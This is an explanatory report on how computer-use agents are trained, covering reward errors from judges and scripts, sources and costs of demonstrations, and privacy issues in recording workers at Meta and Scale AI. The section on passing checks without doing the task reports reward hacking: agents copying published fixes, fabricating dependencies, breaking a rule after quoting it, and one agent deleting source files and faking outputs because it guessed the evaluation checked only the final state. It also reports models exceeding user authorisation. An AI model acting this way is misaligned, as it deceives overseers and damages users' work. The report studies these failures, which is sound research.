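GRPO makes a judge's false acceptances more harmful. When all eight attempts at a hard task fail and the judge wrongly accepts one, that attempt has an advantage of 2.65. A real success has an advantage of only 1.00 when half the group succeeds, so the agent learns more strongly from the judge's mistake.

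Scripts have the opposite weakness and often reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The checker had rejected a valid result in 10.7% of them, and the task itself was broken in another 4.7%. Training on such scores would discourage some correct behaviour. The audit did not cover attempts scored as successes, so it gives no rate of false successes.

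Lu and colleagues found that agents could earn false successes on OSWorld. Some of its tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to declare failure. When an agent ran out of steps, earlier evaluations replaced its last action with this declaration, so an agent that acted aimlessly until the limit got credit for recognising an impossible task. Without this replacement, UI-TARS-1.5's score fell from 23.5% to 18.2%. Agents trained with the older rule as a reward would have learned to waste time.

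### Passing the check without doing the task

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines *reward hacking* as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The reward may be flawed, or the environment may contain a loophole that lets the agent avoid the challenge. Some of the clearest recent cases come from agents that write code or use a text terminal. These agents train against automatic checks, much as GUI agents do.

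*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, during training, models earned rewards by looking up the published fix in a project's version history or copying working code from a leftover folder, instead of repairing the software themselves. The developers removed the old versions and protected the test files from changes.

*Tmax* (2026) describes an agent that had to extract figures from financial documents. It accidentally deleted the originals, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the invoice table by hand. It reasoned that "the task evaluation likely checks the final state". The check gave this attempt a score of 0, but a weaker check might have accepted it.

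Telling agents not to cheat helps only partly. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tested agents on setting up software with missing components, and some made fake replacements so that the setup would pass. Explicitly telling agents not to do this made it less common, but some quoted the rule and then broke it. The samples were small.

Developers can also search for loopholes before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used an agent to look for leaked solutions, closed the leaks it found and ran the agent again. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also monitored attempts and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour, warning that such repairs alone are not enough because a better agent may discover shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

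An agent asked to add up a spreadsheet column could type the expected total into a cell instead of entering a formula. A script that checks only the cell's value would accept it, though the total would be wrong as soon as someone changed a figure. ByteDance inspected UI-TARS-2's rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of reward hacking, but an agent more capable than this 2025 one would probably be better at finding loopholes.

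### Copying people or pursuing outcomes

Imitation has a safety advantage because it keeps an agent close to what people do. Few demonstrators would respond to a lost document by forging a new one. However, the agent also copies people's bad habits, such as closing a warning without reading it.

Outcome rewards can train an agent to perform better than the examples it learned from. In Shapes, one of ByteDance's games, UI-TARS-2 scored 4.6 after SFT and 5.9 after reinforcement learning, compared with 5.4 for people. But an outcome reward does not discourage side effects that the check misses, and a simple check could miss errors like Operator wrongly removing email labels.

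Developers can add RLHF's KL penalty to the outcome reward, as Lai and colleagues did, though Lu and colleagues left it out. The penalty is a crude safeguard because it depends on how unusual an action is, regardless of the harm it does. A click that sends an email to the wrong person gets the same penalty as an equally unlikely click on an empty part of the screen.

Hu and colleagues recommend choosing the method according to the risk. For tasks with irreversible consequences, they favour learning from recorded data and checking the agent with rules before it goes live. They consider live practice better suited to test environments that developers can reset, where a wrong purchase or deletion has no lasting effect.

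More reinforcement learning does not necessarily make a model less restrained. OpenAI tested whether its models went beyond what the user had authorised when a task was hard or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. The test does not show which part of the training made the difference.

### Scores and disclosures in late 2026

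The leading models have little room left to improve on OSWorld-Verified. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed developer-reported scores from 78.7% to 85.4%. According to Yutori, the best complete agent system, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, had reached 90.2% by August, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%.

OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and scripts test each result at an average of 27 checkpoints. Steel.dev tracks the published results and lists the share of checkpoints passed and, where available, the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint.

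| Model | Checkpoints passed | Tasks fully completed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 72.6% | Not listed | Offline tasks only |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 70.6% | Not listed | Average of five runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 69.2% | Not listed | Offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 66.9% | 32.0% | Developer's own control software |

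The exact order is unreliable because the conditions differ. The gap between the two scores is more informative because it shows that even strong agents get something wrong in most of these long tasks. An accounts department may still reject an expense claim that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer model in November, but Steel.dev lists no score for it.

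Developers have disclosed little about how these models learned to use computers. In its launch announcement, OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. That leaves open whether people demonstrated computer tasks or compared the model's attempts, and what supplied the rewards. OpenAI was more specific about Operator, whose training included human demonstrations.

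Hu and colleagues give a second-hand account of the computer-use system Anthropic released in 2024. They say it was trained with both RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. Their account does not explain how Anthropic rewarded computer tasks at the time, and Anthropic's newer models may have been trained differently. The balance of demonstrations, human feedback and automatic rewards behind Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Spark 1.3 is also best treated as undisclosed.

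Tencent's UI-Mate scores 77.0% on the older benchmark, not far behind the leading companies' models, and its training is much better documented. Those companies may well use the same method, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, on a larger scale, but we cannot confirm this from their published scores.

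## Why demonstrations are scarce and what can replace them

Tencent's developers trained UI-Mate on filtered attempts by AI agents. They also collected human demonstrations because, according to *UI-Mate*, agents' attempts are biased towards tasks that agents can already do. Human demonstrations are expensive, though, so developers have tried to get training data from web tutorials, videos, stronger models and very small sets of recordings. How well each substitute works depends on which kind of data is missing.

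### What is missing

The web has many videos of people using computers. For *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found 55,000 of them, about 10,000 hours, starting with searches such as "Excel tutorial". The videos show the pointer moving and text appearing, but they don't include a log of the clicks and keystrokes, which are what a GUI agent has to produce. Web text doesn't have this problem, because a written answer is already in the form that a chat model has to produce.

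Recordings of specialists are scarcer still. Nayak and colleagues reported in early 2026 that current models failed about 60% of tasks in professional desktop software. Their collection covers 87 applications, all open source so that they could release the recordings freely. They argue that these programs work much like their commercial equivalents, as in the case of LibreOffice and Microsoft Office. The argument is less convincing for specialised commercial programs with no close open-source equivalent.

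Even a good recording leaves out the person's reasons, and it rarely shows problems such as an expired login or a file that would not save. Data generated by agents also has gaps. *UI-Mate* describes how short, single-application tasks accumulate because they are easy to produce, while long tasks, transfers of information between applications and recoveries from errors remain rare.

Language is another gap. Wang and colleagues required AgentNet's demonstrators to describe their tasks in English and to use English software where possible, although native Chinese speakers recorded about 86% of the tasks. This rule made the dataset more widely useful, but it meant that these people weren't recorded using their computers as they normally do. Separate collections cover Chinese phone apps, but neither the English nor the Chinese data includes examples of Arabic interfaces, which usually have a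 mirrored layout.

Software also changes. When a redesign moves a button or removes a menu, old recordings show steps that no longer work. Some procedures, such as a company's rules for naming files or the template an accounts department expects, were never public, so no general dataset can supply them.

### What a demonstration costs

AgentNet's costs are unusually well documented. According to Wang and colleagues, part-time annotators recorded 22,000 tasks in six months, at about ten tasks an hour, for roughly $20,000. That implies 2,200 hours of work at about $9 an hour. Adding reasoning written by Claude afterwards raised the total to about $32,000, or $1.45 per task. This figure probably excludes the time the researchers spent building the recorder.

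Simpler tasks take less time to record. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025), two people recorded 312 tasks on Windows in a single day to train an agent called PC Agent-E.

| Collection | Time per task | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| VideoCUA | 20 seconds | Video only |
| PC Agent-E | 3 minutes | Recording |
| AgentNet | 6 minutes | Recording |
| WebGPT | 15 minutes | Browsing and writing an answer |
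| GroundCUA | 60–90 minutes | Labelling the screen elements, with checks |

Specialists would cost far more. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 demonstrations of engineering design software from working engineers. The following assumptions are rough guesses:

- An engineer costs $60 an hour.
- Each recording takes 30 minutes, including preparing the files.
- A second engineer spends 10 minutes checking it.
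- A fifth of the recordings fail the check.

The engineers' time then costs

$$\frac{10{,}000}{0.8} \times \frac{40}{60}\ \text{hours} \times \$60 = \$500{,}000.$$

AgentNet's written reasoning cost about 3.2 cents per step, so at 60 steps per task it would add about $19,000. The total is $519,000, or $52 per demonstration, about 36 times AgentNet's cost. Engineers' time makes up 96% of the total, so using a cheaper model to write the reasoning would save very little. If redesigns made a fifth of the recordings obsolete each year, replacing them would add about $100,000 a year.

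### Turning web tutorials into trajectories

*TongUI* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) built a dataset called GUI-Net-1M from tutorials on YouTube, Bilibili, TikTok, WikiHow and Baidu Experience. The dataset contains a million trajectories from more than 280 applications on five operating systems.

One example is a tutorial on changing the line spacing in Word. Speech recognition first turns the video's narration into text, and a language model breaks the text into rough steps, such as selecting the paragraph and clicking the spacing icon. Software then picks a video frame for each step. An existing agent, UI-TARS, takes each frame and its rough step and outputs a thought and an action, in this case a click at (0.44, 0.16).

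UI-TARS therefore chooses where to click to carry out the tutorial's plan. This makes sense because an agent that could not work out how to change the line spacing may still be able to find an icon that someone has described. But its clicks may differ from those of the tutorial's author, and if it misreads the icons in an unfamiliar program, the dataset will contain its mistakes. The dataset also depends indirectly on human data, since annotators corrected UI-TARS during its training.

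About a third of the material remained after Zhang and colleagues filtered out duplicates, irrelevant content and poor trajectories. Most of the trajectories are only one to three steps long, partly because the software drops any step for which UI-TARS fails to produce a valid action and cuts the trajectory there. A four-step tutorial with a failure at the second step becomes one trajectory of a single step and another of two. The dataset is therefore much better suited to teaching single actions than long tasks.

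Zhang and colleagues report that models trained on the dataset beat baseline agents by 10% on several benchmarks. The results on live websites were less impressive. *AutoWebWorld* (2026), which trained agents on artificial websites, reports that its 3-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter TongUI model on WebVoyager, a test on real websites, by completing 15.1% of the tasks.

The tutorials also come from different years. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the agent encounters several versions of the same program. That probably helps it recognise a button whose appearance has changed, but the agent could also learn a sequence of menus that the current version no longer has.

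### Inferring actions from video

Another approach tries to recover what the person in the video did. An *inverse dynamics model* looks at the screen before and after an action and predicts the action:

$$p(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1}).$$

Inferring a person's action from a screen recording is easier than an agent's job, because the agent has to choose an action before seeing its result. If one frame shows a list of notes and the next an empty note, the person almost certainly created a new one. The model may not be able to tell whether they clicked the button or used a shortcut, but either would be a good action to learn. Actions with no visible effect are harder to infer. Copying text with Ctrl+C changes only the clipboard, so the text may later appear in another window with no recorded cause.

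OpenAI used this method for VPT (Video PreTraining) in 2022. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), OpenAI trained an inverse dynamics model on a small set of Minecraft recordings with known actions, then used it to label a far larger collection of internet videos. An agent learned complex behaviour, such as mining diamonds, from the labelled videos.

*Watch and Learn* (2025) adapts the idea to computer screens. Its model predicts one of six actions: click, release, scroll, type, wait or move. It predicts a location as one of 1,000 positions across the screen and one of 1,000 down it, which made training more stable than predicting exact coordinates. On a 1920-by-1080 screen, each position is about two pixels wide and one pixel high.

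Lu, Xu and colleagues first used a pointer detector to cut their 10,000 hours of video to 7,377 hours of actual computer use. One model then found each action and its start and end times, and a second identified details such as the position of a click or the text typed. GPT-5 wrote a short reason for each step, using the frames before and after it and the narration from the surrounding minutes. The process produced 1.52 million steps from 39,000 of the videos.

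They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these steps and then on human demonstrations, and compared it with the same model trained only on the demonstrations. The success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 9.3% to 15.8%, though the higher figure appears to include some benefit from extra computation at test time. Step accuracy on AgentNetBench rose from 64.1% to 69.3%.

The method still relied on people. Both labelling models learned from logs made with AgentNet's recorder, and the second training stage used human demonstrations from AgentNet and another collection. The baseline in the comparison was also low. Wang and colleagues' agent of the same size, built on the same Qwen model, scored 26.6% without any mined video. The two projects differed in other ways, including their data mixtures, but the gap makes it unclear whether mined video would add much to a well-trained agent.

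*Video2GUI* (2026) supports the same division between broad pretraining and careful fine-tuning. Without the part of pretraining that taught it whole trajectories, the model scored 24.1 on AndroidWorld instead of 31.9. The paper concludes that video gives the model wide knowledge of interfaces, but that the model still needs high-quality data in a second stage to follow complex instructions.

### Collecting attempts by stronger models

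A stronger model can produce demonstrations directly if developers can discard its failures. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) combined more than 100,000 model-generated trajectories with about 36,000 human ones to train an open web agent.

For most of the synthetic trajectories, Google's Gemini 3 Flash worked from the page's accessibility tree, so it could name a button instead of finding it on the screen. Software saved a screenshot at every step and converted each named element into a screen position. The researchers kept the finished attempts that a language model judged successful. The new agent then learned from the screenshots alone, without the accessibility tree.

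Another 16,000 trajectories were made without a model choosing the actions. The links on 500 popular websites were mapped, and a simple program followed a path through each map by scrolling and clicking. A language model then wrote an instruction to match the path. Success was easy to check because the target address was known, but these examples teach only navigation.

Keeping only successful attempts changes which tasks the dataset contains. Suppose a model tries 1,000 easy tasks, with an 80% chance of success at each, and 1,000 hard ones with a 5% chance. A single attempt at each yields about 800 easy successes and 50 hard ones, so hard tasks fall from half of the assignments to 6% of the data. Eight attempts at each task, with one success kept, would yield nearly all of the easy tasks and

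$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$$

of the hard ones, which would then make up a quarter of the data. No number of attempts helps with a task that the model can never complete.

Gupta and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter agent completed 78.2% of WebVoyager tasks on the first try. The Gemini agent that produced most of its synthetic data scored 74.4%, and a system of several models that produced much of the rest scored 78.5%. The new agent performed about as well as both without using the accessibility tree. It did not clearly exceed them, even though human recordings made up 23% of its training mixture.

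*OS-Helix* (2026) describes a similar method for desktop agents, using attempts by Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 800 synthetic tasks, followed by reinforcement learning. Its 27-billion-parameter model scored 52.1% using only the graphical interface, up from 42.6% for the model it started from, and 62.8% when it could also run code. About half of the total improvement therefore depended on letting the agent run code.

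### Getting more from a few demonstrations

He et al. combined human demonstrations with suggestions from a stronger model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first wrote the missing reasoning for each step of their 312 recordings. For each step, they then showed Claude the same screen and the person's previous steps, and asked it nine times what to do next. At a screen with an unsaved document, for example, the person might have opened the File menu, while Claude might suggest pressing Ctrl+S. The person's action and Claude's nine suggestions all became training examples.

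This produced 27,000 examples from roughly 2,700 human steps. Nobody carried out Claude's suggestions or checked that they worked. But each suggestion started from a screen that a person had reached while successfully completing a task, so one bad suggestion could not lead to a series of useless screens.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on these examples and tested it on 141 Windows tasks.

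| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% |
| Trained on human actions only | About 17% |
| Trained on human actions and Claude's suggestions | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.6% |

Training on the human actions alone raised the number of completed tasks by about three, while the full method raised it by about 30. The result therefore shows that 312 recordings can give a stronger model a useful set of situations to respond to, but it is poor evidence that 312 human demonstrations are enough to train an agent. The trained agent also completed more tasks than Claude, but only by about five.

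The skill carried over less well to Linux, where the OSWorld score rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. Success on feasible tasks more than doubled, from 4.4% to 10.9%, but success on the 30 impossible tasks fell from 86.7% to 63.3%. He et al. argue that a weak model can score well on impossible tasks by giving up, so the gain on feasible tasks is the better measure of skill.

### Showing the agent once

A demonstration can also go into the agent's input just before a task, without further training. This suits private procedures especially well, because the person who knows the procedure can record it.

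*ShowUI-Aloha* describes an agent that works this way. After a person records a task, a vision-language model describes each action, the reason for it and its expected result. A planner, based on GPT-4o in the tests, uses these descriptions and the current screen to choose the next action. It uses the recording as guidance, so it can respond to an unexpected dialog box.

To test the agent, people demonstrated a variation of each of 361 tasks based on OSWorld. For example, one task was to copy all files with a certain ending while keeping their folder structure, and the person demonstrated copying a file called "pikachu" from one folder to another. The agent then completed 217 of the original tasks (60.1%). On a representative subset of 30 tasks, it completed 19 with demonstrations and 11 without.

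In one example of how the demonstrations helped, an agent had to edit a file and then record the change in GitHub Desktop, a program that tracks versions of files. Without a demonstration, the agent edited the file but did not copy it into the folder that GitHub Desktop was tracking. It then repeatedly tried to record a change that the program could not detect. With the demonstration, the agent copied the file first.

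Demonstrations helped less with precise mouse control. The agent often confused similar icons or selected too much text when dragging. It also needs at least one demonstration for each type of workflow, and recording one is hardly worthwhile for a job someone will do only once. By late 2026, leading agents scored well above 60% on OSWorld-Verified without demonstrations, so this approach now looks more useful for procedures a general agent could not know.

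UI-Mate is trained to use demonstrations. Software divides a recording into subtasks and shows the agent a checklist of them, with detailed steps only for the current one. The agent never sees the recorded click positions. The training demonstrations leave out minor steps such as scrolling, so the agent has to work them out from the screen. Some demonstrations partly conflict with the screen or have nothing to do with it, which teaches the agent to ignore bad guidance.

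*UI-Mate* compares the 27-billion-parameter agent with and without a demonstration on three sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| 33 long office tasks, fully completed | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| 30 OSWorld tasks, average score | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| 10 very long tasks, mostly game development, average score | 76.8% | 81.2% |

In one game development task, the agent had to set which bullet a character fires. Without a demonstration, it changed only one copy of the character in the current level and treated the task as complete. When a demonstration showed that the setting belonged in the reusable template, the agent changed it there.

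These gains probably overstate what an ordinary user would see. Each demonstration showed the same task the agent then had to do, and for the office tasks it came from a stronger agent's successful attempt. The developers also chose the 30 OSWorld tasks because UI-Mate failed them without help and a stronger agent could solve them. The agent still did worse with a demonstration on four of those tasks, and on three of the ten very long tasks.

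A user is more likely to record one month's expense report and ask the agent to do the next month's. Tencent's developers have 45 human recordings of related but different tasks to test this, but have tried only ten. The demonstrations helped overall once the developers repeated the relevant part to match the number of items in the new task, but they considered the results too unstable to report as a main finding.

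### The case for human recordings

The case for human demonstrations in *UI-Mate* is strongest on tasks that every available model fails, because filtering and GRPO both need at least one successful attempt. A person who knows the software can supply one. *UI-Mate* describes its human recordings, which come from real workflows, as valuable for covering unusual situations that synthetic data tends to miss.

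Several of the substitutes also use human data at an earlier stage. Lu, Xu and colleagues trained their models to recognise actions using logs from AgentNet's recorder. The instructions for UI-Mate's synthetic attempts come partly from AgentNet, so people still helped decide what the agents would practise. These methods get more use out of human recordings, but a developer starting with none could not simply repeat them.

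*UI-Mate* does not report how the agent performs without its human recordings, so the agent's overall scores do not show how much the recordings contributed. The argument for including them is still plausible.

### The case for synthetic practice

The opposing view is that developers can create tasks to fill gaps in their data and let agents learn by attempting them. UI-Mate also did this, sorting tasks by the skills they require and generating more where coverage was thin. Performance on tasks involving several applications was 15.5 percentage points higher than without this sorting, although the paper cautions that the comparison was not fully controlled.

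*AutoWebWorld* provides more direct evidence. It generates websites from explicit lists of possible states and the actions that connect them, so it can verify a trajectory without a person or a model judge. After reinforcement learning on only 16,000 synthetic steps, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 27.4% on WebVoyager, compared with 5.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 26.5% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. GUI-R1's success with 3,000 examples also suggests that training with rewards can work well on a small dataset.

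Artificial websites also let agents practice tasks that real websites block. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) describes virtual web environments that avoid captchas and give accurate feedback. Training without the trajectories collected there substantially lowered the agent's scores on two benchmarks.

*GUICrafter* (2026) compares human-written and automatic tasks within the same training method. Agents trained on human-written tasks did better after the first stage, which used large numbers of unlabelled screenshots, but both groups performed about equally well after a second stage of fine-tuning. Human annotation of the early training data may therefore be unnecessary, even if the later data still has to be good.

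The range of tasks that models can demonstrate is also growing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about a third of He and colleagues' Windows tasks in 2025. A much stronger model in late 2026 should supply successful examples for many of the others. Its developers may have trained it on human demonstrations, but another developer who trains a model on its attempts does not have to collect those demonstrations again.

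Synthetic tasks can be graded incorrectly or be too easy. A language model audited UI-Mate's automatically written success checks and found that about 18% of those that had passed the first filter still did not match their task instructions. Some rejected valid answers, and others tested the wrong thing. Office tasks built around invented files were also too easy, with attempts averaging 38.5 steps, compared with 58.4 for tasks with real documents and spreadsheets.

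The evidence is fairly good that developers no longer need huge collections of human demonstrations for everyday websites and common desktop programs. The evidence is much weaker for specialised software, where models fail more often and developers may not know enough to write realistic tasks or correct checks. A small set of expert recordings could be a reasonable compromise. Recording 312 demonstrations by engineers would cost about $16,000, at an estimated $52 each. The method of He and colleagues could then multiply them, but only if the model could suggest useful alternatives for that software.

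## Recording employees and annotators

Demonstrations are expensive mainly because a developer has to pay someone to perform the task. Office workers are already paid to perform computer tasks, so their employer can record them for little more than the cost of the software. A company with 1,000 employees who each spend six hours a day at a computer could record 6,000 hours in a day, nearly three times the total for AgentNet. Those hours would include the internal procedures and long tasks that commissioned recordings tend to lack.

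To turn a recording of ordinary work into demonstrations, developers have to find where each task begins and ends, write an instruction for it and decide whether it succeeded. Nobody has stated the tasks, and an employee may switch between them, for example by starting an expense report, answering three messages and finishing the report after lunch. A language model can do some of the segmenting and labeling, but it has to read the whole log, including the private parts.

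### What the log contains

In this invented example, a customer service employee at an online shop signs in, looks up an order and receives a message.

| Event | Screenshot | Keystroke log | Person exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in | A row of dots | The password | The employee |
| Looking up an order | A name, an address and past purchases | The order number | A customer |
| A message appears | A colleague writes that she is having surgery on Friday | Nothing | The colleague |

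An employee may have agreed to the recording, but the customers and colleagues whose information appears on screen probably don't know about it. Recording less only partly protects privacy. Leaving out keystrokes keeps typed passwords out of the recording, but a colleague's message still appears in the screenshot.

A recorded password could also end up in the training data. Once the software has merged the key presses, the password becomes the text in a write action, and fine-tuning would make the model more likely to produce those characters. An employee who signs in every morning repeats the same example, which makes the model more likely to memorise it. Deleting the recording later would not remove what the model had learned.

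A more immediate danger is that the stored logs could leak, since anyone who can open them can search them. Meta found a problem of this kind two months after announcing its own recording programme.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Reuters reported on 21 April 2026, citing internal memos, that Meta was installing software on the computers of its US-based employees to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes (carried in Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models*, 2026). The software ran on a list of work-related apps and websites. According to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*, it also took occasional screenshots, and Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company would protect sensitive content and would not use the data in performance reviews.

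Meta wanted the data for agents that could do office work on their own. In an announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the company told staff that AI models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

Occasional screenshots seem poorly suited to teaching the use of menus. A dropdown menu is open for a second or two, and a screenshot taken at any other moment doesn't show its options. The model would learn where someone clicked but not which options they had. Meta may have avoided this by timing its screenshots to the clicks. Keyboard shortcuts are easier to learn because the log includes the keystrokes.

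At first employees could not opt out. Some worried that the software would record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and started a petition against it. By early June the petition had more than 1,500 signatures, and Meta made some concessions. An internal memo let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a BBC report summarised by Toohey (2026) in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Opponents replied that Meta should scrap the programme. More than 1,800 employees eventually signed, according to Business Standard.

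Pausing the recording helps with sensitive work that an employee can foresee, such as uploading a visa document, but does little about a message that arrives without warning. An exemption covers the whole day, but the employee has to ask for it and Meta can presumably refuse. The messages an exempt employee sends also still appear on her colleagues' recorded screens.

Meta suspended the programme around 22 June. An engineer had discovered that the collected data was accessible across the company, Business Standard reports. The News International's *Meta pauses employee activity monitoring after ‘high-priority security’ incident* (2026) says the discovery came during a security review. The exposed material included private messages, employee performance information and conversation transcripts, according to Ferra.ru's *Meta приостановила слежку за сотрудниками* (2026), a Russian summary of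 an Engadget article. Meta said it had no evidence so far that anyone had deliberately exploited the exposure.

The performance information is especially awkward for Meta because the company had promised not to use the recordings to assess employees. That promise protects employees much less if their managers can open the files.

Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reported in mid-September that the programme was still suspended two months after the halt. Meta had not cancelled it permanently and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned.

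Accounts differ on whether the recordings trained any model. In April, Bonifield (2026) wrote in The Verge article *Now Meta will track what employees do on their computers* that employees' activity "is now being used to train" Meta's agents. By September, according to Business Standard, Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained a model on it. Bonifield was relaying the Reuters report on a programme that Meta was still installing, so the sentence probably describes the plan rather than completed training. Two months of recordings would have been enough for an experiment, but Meta has not confirmed that it ran one, so it is also unknown whether recordings of ordinary work improved its agents.

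### Safeguards in research collections

AgentNet's demonstrators had more control over what they exposed. They signed consent forms, chose their own tasks and reviewed each recording before submitting it. Wang and colleagues then applied several layers of privacy checks. Because recordings lasted only minutes, demonstrators could close their email before starting, which is hardly possible for someone whose employer records the whole working day.

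Xiaomi's developers started from a riskier source, logs of people using a phone agent for their own purposes. They removed names and phone, account and order details from the logs.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consent form (AgentNet) | Recording demonstrators without their knowledge | Other people who appear on the screen |
| Review before submission (AgentNet) | Private details that the demonstrator notices | Details that are brief, hidden or easy to miss |
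| Layered privacy checks (AgentNet) | Mistakes in the demonstrator's own review | Details that look harmless to an outsider |
| Removing personal fields (Xiaomi-GUI-0) | Direct identification by name or number | Personal facts in ordinary sentences and pictures |

Review by the demonstrator is probably the most valuable of these safeguards, because she knows which details are private. An outside reviewer can recognise a credit card number but may not realise that a folder's name refers to a relative's divorce. The demonstrator may still miss private details that are not visible on screen. The web page code and accessibility trees in AgentNet's recordings can contain such text, for example the email address behind a displayed name, and few people would read through all of it.

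Removing fields works best when the information has a recognisable format. A message such as "I'm seeing the cancer specialist near Leo's school at four" contains no phone, account or order number, but anyone who knows the family could identify the writer even if the software removed "Leo". Removing fields also doesn't establish that the phone's owner and the person on the other end of the chat agreed to the use of the log.

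Redaction can damage the training data too. Suppose a user asks an agent to address a parcel to Anna Berg, and the software blacks out the name in the instruction and the screenshot but leaves write("Anna Berg") as the action to learn. The model is then trained to type a name it cannot see, which rewards making one up. If the software also removes the name from the action, the example no longer teaches the agent to copy the name. Developers could replace the real name with the same invented one in the instruction, every screenshot and the action, but they would have to edit the screenshots convincingly.

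Recording is safest on a computer with nothing private on it. ByteDance's annotators correct its agent on virtual computers, which need not contain anyone's own files. But such recordings are less realistic, and real files and interruptions are much of the reason to record ordinary work.

AgentNet's checks had to work before its public release, because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded. A company that keeps its recordings private can still delete a file when it finds a password in it. But outsiders can inspect a public dataset and report what the checks missed, while employees in Meta's programme had to rely on the company to find its own mistakes.

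### The complaints about Outlier

Companies also monitor annotators to check their work, which raises some of the same questions even when nobody intends to train an agent on the data. On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb announced five complaints against the American company Scale AI in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Scale AI runs Outlier, where more than 900,000 freelancers, by noyb's count, do tasks such as writing prompts and ranking answers. Scale AI's customers include Meta, which also owns 49% of the company.

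The complaints concern the monitoring of these workers. They are not about recording demonstrations for GUI agents. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that noyb filed one complaint each in France, Italy and the Netherlands and two in Austria, each on behalf of one worker. They allege breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law:

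- **Tracking.** Advertising and analytics tools allegedly followed workers while they did their tasks.
- **Identity checks.** Workers allegedly had to submit identity documents and videos of their faces repeatedly to Persona, a verification company.
- **Access to data.** Four workers allegedly asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and received no answer.

The tracking allegation most resembles recording demonstrations. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes up to 19 trackers, with keystrokes and mouse movements recorded every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris-based group, found they could reconstruct a video of the whole work session from the resulting file. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint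 attributes the keystroke and mouse logging to Fullstory, an analytics tool.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that it needs the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by 3 November, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

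Scale AI also uses a separate screen-monitoring tool on some projects, and its notice about that tool fits poorly with the emphasis on consent. As Popular AI points out, the company states in the notice that it relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent under the GDPR. This legal basis requires weighing the company's needs against the workers' rights. Workers switch the tool on themselves and may refuse, but they then can't do paid work on projects that require it. This may still be lawful.

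According to the notice, the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. The screenshots may include other tabs, notifications and information about third parties. Scale AI deletes screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and may keep video for 90 days. Short retention would limit the damage from a leak like Meta's. But automated checks of the screenshots can also lead the company to withhold payment or suspend an account, in severe cases after a single screenshot, so a worker could lose pay or account access because of an error in the checks.

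No published evidence shows that any of these recordings trained a model. Scale AI told Reuters that it does not use contributors' personal data to train its customers' models. The prompts and rankings that workers are hired to produce do go into training. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which the company has since updated, allowed a broader use of information about workers' activity, including research and testing to improve its own and its customers' products. Under that wording, improving a product could include training a model on keystrokes, but did not have to.

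The monthly volume of such recordings could be large, but one screenshot a minute would make poor training data. AgentNet's demonstrators took about one action every 19 seconds. At that rate, roughly two thirds of actions would have no screenshot, and Scale AI says the tool does not log keystrokes separately. The alleged tracking files would be more useful because they combine pointer movements and typing with enough information to rebuild the screen, but they would mostly show people rating answers on one website. If DiPLab's account is accurate, the company's policy is a bigger barrier to using these files as demonstrations than their format.

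### What employers and workers stand to gain

Meta justified recording its staff by saying in its announcement that "our models need real examples of how people actually use them". The shortage of demonstrations gives this argument some support. Employees might also benefit if agents took over the tedious parts of their jobs.

Scale AI has a different reason for monitoring freelancers. Its customers pay for human judgement, not answers pasted from a chatbot. Detecting pasted answers probably requires some monitoring, but it is harder to see why it would require sending data to LinkedIn or Facebook, as noyb alleges Scale AI does.

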